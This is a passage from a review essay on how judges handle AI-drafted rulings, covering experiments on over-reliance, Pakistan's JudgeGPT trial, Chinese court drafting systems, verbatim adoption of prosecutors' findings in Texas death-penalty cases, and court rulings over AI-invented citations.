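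In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, but the court rejected none on the grounds covered by the audit. Its 100% acceptance rate is close to the 93% (86 of 92) that a flawless reviewer would have had, so the rate alone gives little sign that review missed all six.

No AI was involved in these decisions, so the audit supports the objection that human review in an overworked court can be close to a formality before AI arrives. It also measures how well the court was doing without AI drafts, which most discussions of such drafts lack.

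### The experiment with law students

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It turns the scanned file into text and finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out quotations and tables from those pages. The software searches the original file for each one and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, citing the passages. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

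This order of steps keeps invented quotations out of the evidence. It protects less well against a genuine quotation that proves the wrong point, or against a page the software never retrieved.

The researchers tested the tool on 66 law students, who first received 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. The students then reviewed real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. They all used the same checklist of requirements, but only one group saw the AI's recommendations. The table shows how often each group, and the AI alone, gave the right answer.

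| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof of the agreement | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

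Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They did best when the answer was hard to find in many pages of evidence but easy to confirm once pointed out. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. Even matching the assistant would be a good result, since Vaccaro and her co-authors found that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone.

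The gain in accuracy came largely from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had no major defect, compared with 9% for students with it. The evidence that the tool protects defendants from the worst errors is much weaker. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students alone caught eight of them and students with the assistant caught nine. The tool seems to have helped more when the claimant asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, where students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 errors and students alone caught 11.

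The students who worked alone also caught eight of 11 major defects, while the court had caught none of the six in the audit. They had a checklist and ten minutes per case instead of four, which may have mattered more than the AI did. Spending six more minutes on each of 30,000 requests a year would take 3,000 hours, or the work of about two full-time lawyers. But the students' false alarms would also have taken up the court's time and sent many sound claims back to the claimants.

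### How the study measured over-reliance

The assistant was wrong about 7% of the time on average, and Worledge and colleagues used these mistakes to measure over-reliance. They counted over-reliance when a student followed a wrong recommendation and another student, who reviewed the same case without AI, got the answer right.

When the AI was wrong, students using it caught most of the mistakes but tended to get slightly fewer cases right than students working alone, like the careful reviewer in the invented set of 1,000 cases. The researchers found some over-reliance on the AI for one requirement after another, though it affected only a few cases each time.

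They measured appropriate reliance the same way, by counting cases in which one student accepted a correct recommendation and the other, who didn't have it, got the answer wrong. There were more of these, so the tool improved accuracy overall.

The measure compares two different people, so any single pair may differ because one student was more careful. Random assignment should even this out over many cases, but the assistant made too few mistakes on each requirement to give precise figures. However, the assistant had made these mistakes on real court files, while many earlier experiments used planted errors.

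The results may not apply to court staff for other reasons too. The students were new to the task, while staff often have months of experience and hundreds of cases behind them. The study lasted only four hours, so it couldn't test whether people grow complacent after weeks of good recommendations. Staff who have only four minutes might catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, or might benefit more from its help. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which should provide better evidence on these questions.

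The Default Assistant also lacks some features that lead people to accept a draft. Students had to record their own answer to each part of the checklist, so they could not accept everything with one signature. The checklist named every requirement, which made omissions easier to notice. Each question also had a right answer in the file. In the contract dispute, a tool like this could help the judge check whether the claim was filed in time, but little can be inferred from the study about how a draft would affect the amount of damages.

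### Summaries, highlights and drafting help

Much of the Default Assistant's value may come from getting people to return to the case file. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment with 206 law students. The students read legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, to find particular information and judge each complaint's quality. One group had important passages highlighted by AI, one had a one-sentence AI summary, one had both, and one had neither.

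Highlighting made students about 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. The summary made no difference to speed or quality. Students given both were faster than those given neither but slower than those given only the highlighting, so the summary may have distracted them.

A highlight directs readers to a passage they still have to read, whereas they must either trust a summary or check it against the whole document. This difference could explain the result, but a single sentence is a poor substitute for a full draft, which would save far more writing. Nielsen and colleagues also did not test what happens when the AI is wrong, so we can infer little about over-reliance from the unchanged quality.

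An experiment by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, which Worledge and colleagues cite, tested work closer to drafting. Fifty-nine law students completed legal writing assignments, and access to GPT-4 made them much faster but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. Both experiments support the claim that AI saves lawyers time, but they do not show whether the students would have noticed a well-written draft that was wrong.

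### What legal professionals say about algorithms and what they do

Judges and lawyers often say they are wary of AI, but they do not always act that way. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 1,019 Americans who had experience in policing or law. In the first, participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another forecast and could change their own. The researchers attributed the same forecast to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the participant.

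The researchers measured influence by dividing the change in a participant's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 30%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 40% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Most participants (79%) gave the advice less weight than their own estimates. They gave slightly more weight to the algorithm than to the judge, and much less to the survey than to either. The forecast was the same each time, so anchoring on the number cannot explain these differences, and participants must have been responding to its source. But on a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the difference between the algorithm and the judge could have been due to chance.

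The second experiment was about whether to issue a warrant after a facial recognition match. Participants relied on an algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In the third experiment, on sentencing, participants gave an algorithm's recommendation as much weight as a judge's, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers.

After the first experiment, participants explained why they had or had not trusted the advice. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors", but had changed their forecasts to match the algorithm's exactly. Another said that algorithms were good but had ignored the advice. A judge's stated distrust of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat a draft.

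Only 2.8% of the participants were judges, too few for Kennedy and colleagues to analyse separately. All participants gave an estimate before seeing any advice, and the advice was a single number without reasons. The survey ended in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed a great deal since.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on JudgeGPT, a chatbot they developed with the country's judicial academy using OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open.

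The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. Two groups had access to JudgeGPT, and the table shows how much more each of them used it than the group without access.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
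| General course without JudgeGPT | 182 | – | – |

The training in how to use JudgeGPT consisted of six evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It warned judges about bias and invented citations and taught them to check answers against the sources. So the judges who received the most specific warnings about the tool also used it most.

The training also changed what judges used the AI for. Compared with judges who had taken the general course, they asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions. The lecturers had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers. This is better evidence than most for the effect of training because it comes from logs of what judges typed rather than from their own descriptions.

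Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had been in the first group to receive JudgeGPT and the training. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

This estimate comes from comparing districts with many early-trained judges to districts with few, before and after the training. The researchers compared districts rather than the three groups because the court records cover whole districts and stop at the end of 2024, before the judges on the general course had started. As a result, they cannot separate JudgeGPT's effect on the number of cases from that of the course that came with it.

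The increase is also surprisingly large given how little the judges used the AI. If the trained fifth of judges produced all of it, they must have each resolved about 30% more cases. Yet trained judges sent only about five prompts a week on average, while a typical judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month. A single prompt can save hours, and trained judges may have passed on to colleagues what they learned, but the true effect could easily be smaller.

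The extra speed did not lead to more appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance. Supporters of AI drafting can reasonably take this as a sign that the faster rulings were not obviously worse. But these appeals went to another judge within the same court system, and they show only how often someone challenged a ruling. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet measure how often higher courts reversed the rulings, because such appeals can take years.

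### What the Pakistani judges handed over

Judges in the trial also submitted about 4,000 of their rulings from before and after the training. Detection software classified more of the later text as AI-written when the judge had access to JudgeGPT. For the group with the specific training, however, the estimate was too imprecise to exclude the possibility of no change.

The researchers had a GPT model compare the quality of earlier and later rulings by the same judge. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who repeated some of the comparisons agreed with the model 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). However, a GPT model may favour writing that resembles its own. A reader would also need the case file to tell whether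 a ruling left out a party's best argument.

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have decided what the text should say and asked JudgeGPT to write, edit or format it. In another fifth, the judge delegated substantive work, such as assessing which decision was right, producing the reasoning, or writing an order with little input from the judge.

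Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair description of most of the prompts, but in about a fifth of them judges handed over substantive work. A judge who sent 200 prompts and followed the average pattern would have done this about 40 times. The logs do not record whether judges then rewrote the answers completely, used them to test views they already held, or copied them into their rulings.

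The trial also did not measure over-reliance. Nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's answers or checked how often judges accepted wrong ones. The trial provides good evidence that judges will use such a tool and some evidence that they resolve more cases with it, but it is still unknown whether their decisions became more or less accurate.

### Drafting systems in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have built AI drafting into their official systems. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of court AI in three countries that shares its name with the Pakistani tool, describes national and local systems in China that find similar cases and draft judgments. Shenzhen's courts introduced one of the most ambitious, based on language models, in 2024. Newsgd, a news site in Guangdong province, reports that it can analyse the facts and legal issues of a case, identify precedents and generate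 the reasoning for a judgment.

The published results are almost entirely about speed. The court says each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The system now covers 85 procedures, and courts in dozens of other cities are due to adopt it.

Those figures imply an average of 495 cases per judge in 2024, but Newsgd had earlier put the usual figure at nearly 600. The two may count cases differently, but measured against 600, the increase would be about 24%, not 50%. The court had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the increase was due to AI. None of these figures measures how many drafts were wrong or how often judges changed them.

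A Shenzhen court's guidelines stress that AI should not replace judges, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent*. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in the city where the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons. Liu and Li expect this division of work to last however good the models become, because the judge will still be responsible for the result.

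The order should limit the model's influence on the outcome, but Liu and Li see a danger that the model may strengthen whatever the judge already thinks. In an interview in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu says that a judge with such a convenient tool may write and think less thoroughly: "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want."

In the contract dispute, a judge who leaned towards €40,000 after a first look at the file could get four persuasive pages from AI supporting that figure, without having to test it by writing out the reasons. Judges are open to this kind of error even without AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the weaknesses researchers have studied in legal decision-makers.

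Liu and Li tested their idea in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence. The danger is therefore still a reasonable worry, but it has not been established.

### The missing test with sitting judges

Liu and Li's experiment seems to come closest to testing how judges respond to AI-written reasons. No published study appears to have given sitting judges complete AI drafts with known mistakes and counted how many they caught. Researchers in Los Angeles knew which recommendations were wrong, but their reviewers were students. Judges did use the AI in Pakistan, though nobody recorded which of its answers were wrong.

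The models in these studies are also older than the ones courts can use now. The prosecution memos came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, JudgeGPT used the GPT-4 family, and the Default Assistant used GPT-4.1. A current model would probably misread fewer files and overlook fewer unlawful searches, so the error rates are out of date. The findings about people may stay valid longer, because a better model's rare mistakes will appear in drafts that are at least as well written and no easier to doubt.

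## What past rulings show about judges who sign text written by others

For decades, judges have signed, with little or no change, text that a party or another person wrote. This practice, called verbatim adoption, offers some evidence of how judges might treat AI drafts. The original text often stays in the court file, so researchers and appeal courts can compare it with the ruling line by line.

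### Death penalty reviews in Harris County

The most detailed count comes from Harris County, Texas, which has accounted for a disproportionate share of American executions. A prisoner sentenced to death there can ask the trial court to re-examine the case, often with evidence the jury never heard. Under a 1995 state law, both sides send the judge proposed findings, which are numbered statements of fact and law. The judge must then make written findings and may recommend that the state's highest criminal court grant or refuse relief. That court makes the final decision but routinely adopts the trial judge's findings.

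For *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (2018), Steiker, Marcus and Posel compared each of the prosecutors' proposals with the findings the judge signed, using files from two state archives and the county clerk. They had complete records for 199 of the 200 or more sets of findings signed since 1995. Prosecutors had opposed relief in 191 of these.

| What the judge signed | Sets of findings |
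|---|---|
| The prosecutors' text, with their heading unchanged | 167 |
| The prosecutors' text, with cosmetic changes such as a new title | 16 |
| A refusal of relief that included the judge's own work | 2 |
| A recommendation to grant relief | 6 |
| **Total** | **191** |

Judges adopted everything the prosecutors proposed in 183 of 191 sets of findings (96%). Most of these rulings still had "Proposed" in the title. Of the 40 judges with complete records, 34 had adopted every finding the prosecutors proposed to them.

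The prosecutors may have been right in most cases, but they wanted to win, and many of the sets they wrote contained more than a hundred findings. One judge adopted 886 findings over seven proceedings without changing any. A judge who had weighed each one would probably have found at least a few that were overstated.

The dates also suggest haste. In one case, prosecutors filed 105 findings and the judge signed them the next day. In another, a judge signed the prosecutors' findings in a colleague's case ten days before the prisoner's lawyers filed theirs. She later withdrew her order as "signed in error", but by then the colleague had signed an identical copy. Handwritten notes in the files suggest that prosecutors gave some judges copies privately, so those judges may have had longer to read than the dates imply. If prosecutors did this, the prisoners' lawyers had no chance to respond to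 those copies.

Errors in the signed findings are better evidence of poor review. Anthony Medina argued that his trial lawyers should have obtained records of his good behaviour in jail. His lead lawyer replied that he had deliberately left them out because such evidence rarely impresses juries. The transcript contradicts this. The defence had argued to the jury that Medina behaved well in jail, and the prosecutor had objected that there was no evidence for it. The judge still signed all 254 of the prosecutors' findings, which called the lawyer's account credible and misspelled his colleague's name throughout. The judge could not have found the contradiction by reading the draft alone.

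In Steven Butler's case, the state's highest criminal court told the trial court to reconsider findings that relied on a psychologist who had since agreed to stop assessing death row prisoners for intellectual disability. The trial court asked only the prosecutors for new findings. They deleted "credible" from at least 19 references to the psychologist's statement and changed almost nothing else, and the judge signed the new version.

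Steiker and colleagues work at a university clinic on capital punishment, and Marcus represents Medina in federal court, so their choice of illustrations may be one-sided. The counts do not depend on those illustrations. Nobody knows how many prisoners would have won if the judges had written the findings themselves, so there is no baseline to compare the counts with. At least one prisoner, Martin Draughon, lost in the state courts on findings the prosecutors had written and later won in federal court.

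The 96% is not a forecast for AI drafts either. Steiker and colleagues attribute the rubber-stamping partly to limited resources, the way Texas selects its judges and the lack of consequences, and other courts differ on all of these. But similar cases have occurred outside Harris County. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Alabama courts adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, with "proposed" still in the title. Judges can evidently sign grave decisions for which they are fully responsible after very little review.

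### How appeal courts test for independent judgment

When a losing party complains that the judge copied someone else's text, an appeal court has to decide whether the judge reached the decision independently. The leading American case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, in which a woman accused a city of refusing to hire her because of her sex. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum with findings in her favour. Her lawyer then drafted fuller findings, and the city could object to them at length.

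In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court restored a trial judge's decision that a federal appeals court had overturned. The appeals court had often condemned judges for announcing a decision and leaving the winner to write the findings, and it thought the practice justified close scrutiny of the record, according to the extract in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015). The justices also criticised verbatim adoption, but they held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the judge's own, and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong. The judge in this case had set the framework before the winner's lawyer drafted the findings, and the final text differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

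American appeals courts have continued to disagree about how suspicious to be of findings that a judge signed but someone else wrote. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1996) noted that several other circuits take into account a judge's lack of personal attention to the findings, and said its own approach was even more critical.

In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets*, a trading company sued a father and son for debts on their accounts. The judge took almost all of his judgment word for word from the closing submissions of the company's barrister, according to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013). The Court of Appeal did not object to copying as such. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises its position that a judge may rely extensively on a party's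 text, even for the reasons that decide the case, if the judge acknowledges doing so and makes clear that they have fully considered the other side's case and exercised independent judgment.

The Court of Appeal strongly criticised the judge but dismissed the Crinions' appeal. His judgment gave the impression that he had not engaged with their arguments, but the appeal judges read it as a whole and were satisfied that he had done his job. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports that the Crinions had also focused their appeal on the copying rather than the underlying claims.

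The Canadian case of *Cojocaru* concerned a child injured at birth. Mondaq reports that the trial judge copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs, or 87%, from the family's submissions without attribution. A majority of the Court of Appeal of British Columbia ordered a new trial. The judge had not explained why he rejected the hospital's and doctors' counter-arguments, and the majority thought a reasonable observer would therefore not be convinced that he had examined all the evidence and reached his own conclusions. Even the dissenting appeal judge warned that a party's submissions are "argumentative and partisan", according to Ng Ariss (2011), and that a judge who borrows from them must take care not to overlook the other side's case.

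The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed with the majority. It presumed that judges act with integrity and impartiality. To rebut that presumption, a losing party needs strong evidence that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. The court said extensive copying is a practice "to be discouraged" (as quoted by vLex), but does not rebut the presumption by itself. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the case, the trial judge had also rejected some of the family's submissions and discussed some issues in his own words.

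The justices then examined the merits and upheld the judgment against only one of the defendants (Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013)). The trial judge was entitled to the presumption that he had decided the case himself, but much of what he decided was wrong. The appeal corrected those errors without anyone having to establish how he had worked, but it took two further courts to do so, and most rulings are never appealed that far.

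### The presumption and AI drafts

In all three cases, the courts upheld the judge's decision despite the complaint about copying. Courts have good reasons to presume that judges do their job. Judges deliberate in private, and if a losing party could demand an account of how the judge reached each conclusion, few cases would end. But because the courts presume that judges weighed both sides, their decisions to uphold copied rulings are weak evidence that the judges did so.

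Lee applies *Cojocaru* to AI and thinks that a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail its test. That seems to overestimate the losing party's chances. The defendants in *Cojocaru* could compare the ruling with the family's submissions and count the copied paragraphs, and their challenge still failed. A party who suspects an AI draft usually has no text to compare with the ruling, and Lee points out that the Quebec guidelines do not require judges to disclose their use of AI.

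An AI draft could also pass the tests that appeal courts apply. These courts look for signs in the text that the judge engaged with the losing side and gave reasons on the disputed points. Those signs used to be fairly good evidence that the judge had considered the case, because it was hard to write three sensible paragraphs rejecting the defence's argument without having thought about it. A language model can write such paragraphs in seconds. In the contract dispute, an AI draft that answers each of the losing party's arguments would look more independent than the judgment in *Crinion*, even if the judge had signed the draft without reading it.

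Changes to the text are better evidence, since the judge has to make them. In *Anderson*, the appeal judges could see that the final findings differed from the lawyer's draft. Appeal judges could make the same comparison with an AI draft only if the court had kept the original and was willing to disclose it.

### The withdrawn orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

In 2025, the US judges Henry Wingate and Julien Neals acknowledged AI errors in two very different rulings. Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, News From The States reports. Neals' opinion of 30 June was in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Between them, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to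 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Neals (2025) explains in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers had only a verbal rule against this, which he has since put in writing. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case record.

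Both judges say the drafts did not go through the normal review, which has several levels, including a citation check with special software. Wingate calls the failure "a lapse in human oversight".

If the drafts did skip that review, these orders are poor evidence about automation bias in a judge who reviews an AI draft, but better evidence that a judge's signature does not guarantee that a judge has checked the text. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the faulty rulings, and readers would have assumed that a judge had checked them. The letters do not explain how a judge came to sign an unreviewed draft, or how closely either judge had read the draft he or she signed.

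Wingate replaced his order three days after issuing it. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after Neals' ruling, and he then withdrew it. He writes that this avoided any irreparable harm. That may be true for the parties, but other lawyers could have cited the opinion during those three weeks.

Wingate adds that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm facts and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. Outsiders can't easily test this. If the clerk's tool summarised the record and the judge relied on the summary, the summary could have influenced which facts seemed important without introducing a false statement. His new safeguards target visible errors. A second clerk now reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. The printouts should stop invented cases almost completely, but they won't reveal a relevant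 case that the draft failed to cite.

### Invented authorities in Quebec

In March 2026, the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court ruling cited cases that do not exist. The ruling, in a commercial fraud dispute, ordered the defendants to pay more than $120 million. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that they have appealed and allege that the ruling relies on invented Supreme Court of Canada decisions.

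Lee writes that the judge had used AI, but nobody has confirmed this, and CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) describes it only as a possibility. It is plausible, since the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that several of its judges were already using AI tools on their own in 2024, without court oversight. But the invented cases could also have come from a lawyer's submissions, in which case the judge would have trusted the lawyer rather than a machine. Either way, if the allegation is correct, nobody looked up the cases before the judge signed a very large award.

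The following month, another judge of the same court dealt with a clearer case. A company that runs a care residence claimed that Quebec's health authority owed it about $1.2 million for a period of nearly two years. The parties chose an arbitrator, who heard them for half a day and dismissed the claim because the company had missed the contract's 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The only authorities he cited to support his own reasoning were an academic article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which exist.

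In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court of Québec annulled the arbitration award. Justice Martin Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. The arbitrator may use researchers, clerks and the lawyers' notes, but must remain responsible for writing the reasons. Sheehan also cited the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to write down reasons for it. This gives some judicial support to the critics' claim that judges decide partly as they write.

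The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan thought no expert was needed, because a civil court decides on the balance of probabilities and each invented reference led to an unrelated decision or to nothing. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated" his role of reviewing the result. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, calls the decision a "bombshell" and traces it to the principle that the person who decides a case must be the one who hears it.

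The arbitrator may nonetheless have reached the right result. The losing parties had also argued that the 90-day deadline was unlawful, and Sheehan rejected that argument, partly because the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. He annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached it, so his ruling separated the question of whether a decision is correct from whether it is the decision-maker's own.

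Five invented authorities were thus enough to set aside the arbitrator's award, while 321 copied paragraphs were not enough to set aside the judgment in *Cojocaru*. The legal settings differ, since *Cojocaru* was an appeal from a judge and the other case was a challenge to a private arbitration, but the evidence differs too. Someone who copies a party's argument may have thought hard about it and agreed, whereas an arbitrator who cites a decision that does not exist cannot have read it.

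The invented citations alone do not prove Sheehan's conclusion. The arbitrator could have studied the contract, decided that the claim was late, and only then asked AI to write up his reasons with supporting cases, and the evidence would be the same. Sheehan answers that the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

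He also limited the decision. An award might survive if the arbitrator had made little use of AI or used it on a minor issue. On an ordinary appeal, where the court examines whether the decision was wrong, a sound result might stand despite how it was produced. A party who loses in court because of an AI draft may therefore find it harder to overturn the ruling than these parties did.

### Errors that leave a trace

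These cases came to light because an invented citation is easy to check and hard to explain away. Anyone with access to a legal database can find that the cited case does not exist, without knowing anything about the dispute or how the judge worked.

Other faults are much harder to prove. The AI draft in the contract dispute might devote a paragraph to the claimant's delay in finding a new supplier and half a sentence to the lost customers. If every statement in it is true, the claimant's lawyer has no error to report. If the draft leaves out the defendant's argument about the cap on damages, the defendant will notice, but can't tell from the text whether the judge overlooked the argument or thought it too weak to mention. An appeal court may presume that the judge considered it.

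The known failures are a biased sample because they include only those that someone noticed. They show that judges and arbitrators sometimes sign text nobody has properly checked, but not how often, because nobody knows how many rulings began as AI drafts or how many bad ones went unnoticed. Canadian researchers have counted 249 invented citations in 138 decisions, mostly from the parties' submissions. National Magazine points out that this figure includes only the citations that judges caught and wrote about.

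Detection also depends on having an opponent with a lawyer. The losing side or its lawyers spotted the problem in the orders of Neals and Wingate and in the Quebec award. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond, so usually nobody would have looked for problems.

A fall in visible failures could also mislead courts. As models invent fewer cases, such scandals should become rarer even if judges review drafts no more carefully.

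### A party's draft and an AI draft

Adopting a party's draft verbatim is in some ways the safer practice. The judge knows which side wrote the text, and the other side can often see it and challenge it, as the city did in *Anderson*. If the judge copies it anyway, an appeal court can compare the ruling with the original.

None of this applies to an AI draft that stays in the judge's chambers. A prisoner in Harris County could find out that the prosecutor had written the ruling against him, but parties cannot object to an AI draft they have never seen, and an appeal court cannot tell which words in the ruling are the judge's.

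That knowledge did little to help the prisoners, however. Both sides could file proposed findings and the prosecutors' bias was obvious, but judges still adopted all of the prosecutors' text in 96% of contested sets. Knowing about a slant protects against it only if the judge is willing to act on that knowledge. An AI drafter doesn't represent either side, so a fairly neutral AI draft might have been better for Medina than 254 findings from the office seeking his execution. If a court already signs whatever the winning side submits, replacing that side's draft with an AI draft could be an improvement, provided that the model doesn't have the same slant.

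Courts could recover some of the protection by sending the AI draft to both parties and inviting objections before the judge signs. The defendant in the contract dispute would point out the missing cap, and the claimant could argue that €40,000 ignores the lost customers. Some courts already publish tentative rulings for the parties to argue about. But the exchange would take up some of the time the draft saved, and rules on the secrecy of deliberations, like those that bound the Quebec arbitrator, might not allow it. It also wouldn't help a defendant who never responds.

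## Whether deciding first, warnings and training protect the judge's judgment

In *Anderson*, the trial judge had decided who should win before the winner's lawyer drafted the findings. Some judges who use AI think deciding first matters more than who or what writes the text. If the judge settles the case first, a draft can influence much less. Other remedies are meant to make the reviewer more careful, through warnings, accountability and training, or to make the draft easier to check.

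### Judges who want the first look

In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel warns that generative AI tends to build an argument around whatever conclusion the question implies. That suits a lawyer, who has already taken a side. But if a judge uses AI before reading the record and hearing the arguments, he writes, it "can start shaping your analysis instead of supporting it". He advises judges to begin with issues where they already know the answer, to learn where the tool helps and where it doesn't.

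An American Bar Association panel that included Samuel Thumma, a judge on the Arizona Court of Appeals, set out a more detailed routine. Thomson Reuters' *From bot to bench* lists its seven steps. The judge decides whether the task suits AI, chooses a secure tool and reviews the case before the AI does. The judge then uploads only permitted material, uses neutral prompts, and personally writes the findings of fact, the views on credibility and the legal conclusions. Finally, the judge verifies everything and reads the whole document line by line, including the parts AI did not touch. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to courts and had a manager on the panel, so it has an interest in making their use look safe.

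Thumma also offered a shorter test: "If you wouldn't let a clerk do it, don't let AI do it." This test allows more than the seven steps do, because clerks in many American chambers draft findings and legal conclusions. In the contract dispute, AI could write all four pages of reasons under the clerk test, but little more than the procedural history under the seven steps.

### Experiments on deciding first

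Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, directly tested the effect of deciding first. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of threats and one of trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI, that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

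Half the participants gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's assessment and chose whether to confirm or change it. The other half reviewed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment. The table shows how many participants were right in the third case.

| | Decided first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, without the AI's assessment on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
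| Decision to confirm or change the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The 66.2% is an unaided baseline, because these people had not yet seen the AI's assessment of the case. Deciding first clearly produced better first judgments. But after the same people saw the AI's wrong assessment, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32, and their remaining advantage over the other group was small enough to be due to chance.

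Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's verdict outright, and ten of those had decided first. Most of the others who answered wrongly chose "medium", although the witnesses all pointed the same way. Similarly, a judge who had noted €70,000 and then read a draft proposing €40,000 might choose a figure in between without agreeing with the draft.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine defendants, and the AI was wrong about three of them. This time participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18.1 among those who decided first and 28.2 among those who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 for those who decided first and 70.8 for the others. But after both groups had seen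 the AI's assessments, about 30% of each group judged all three of the defendants the AI got wrong correctly.

All the participants were lay people working online, who had nothing at stake and did not have to write reasons. A judge who has spent two hours on the file and written down why the claimant should get €70,000 has more grounds for keeping to that figure. But Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the cases easy, and a judge may be easier to sway in a close case.

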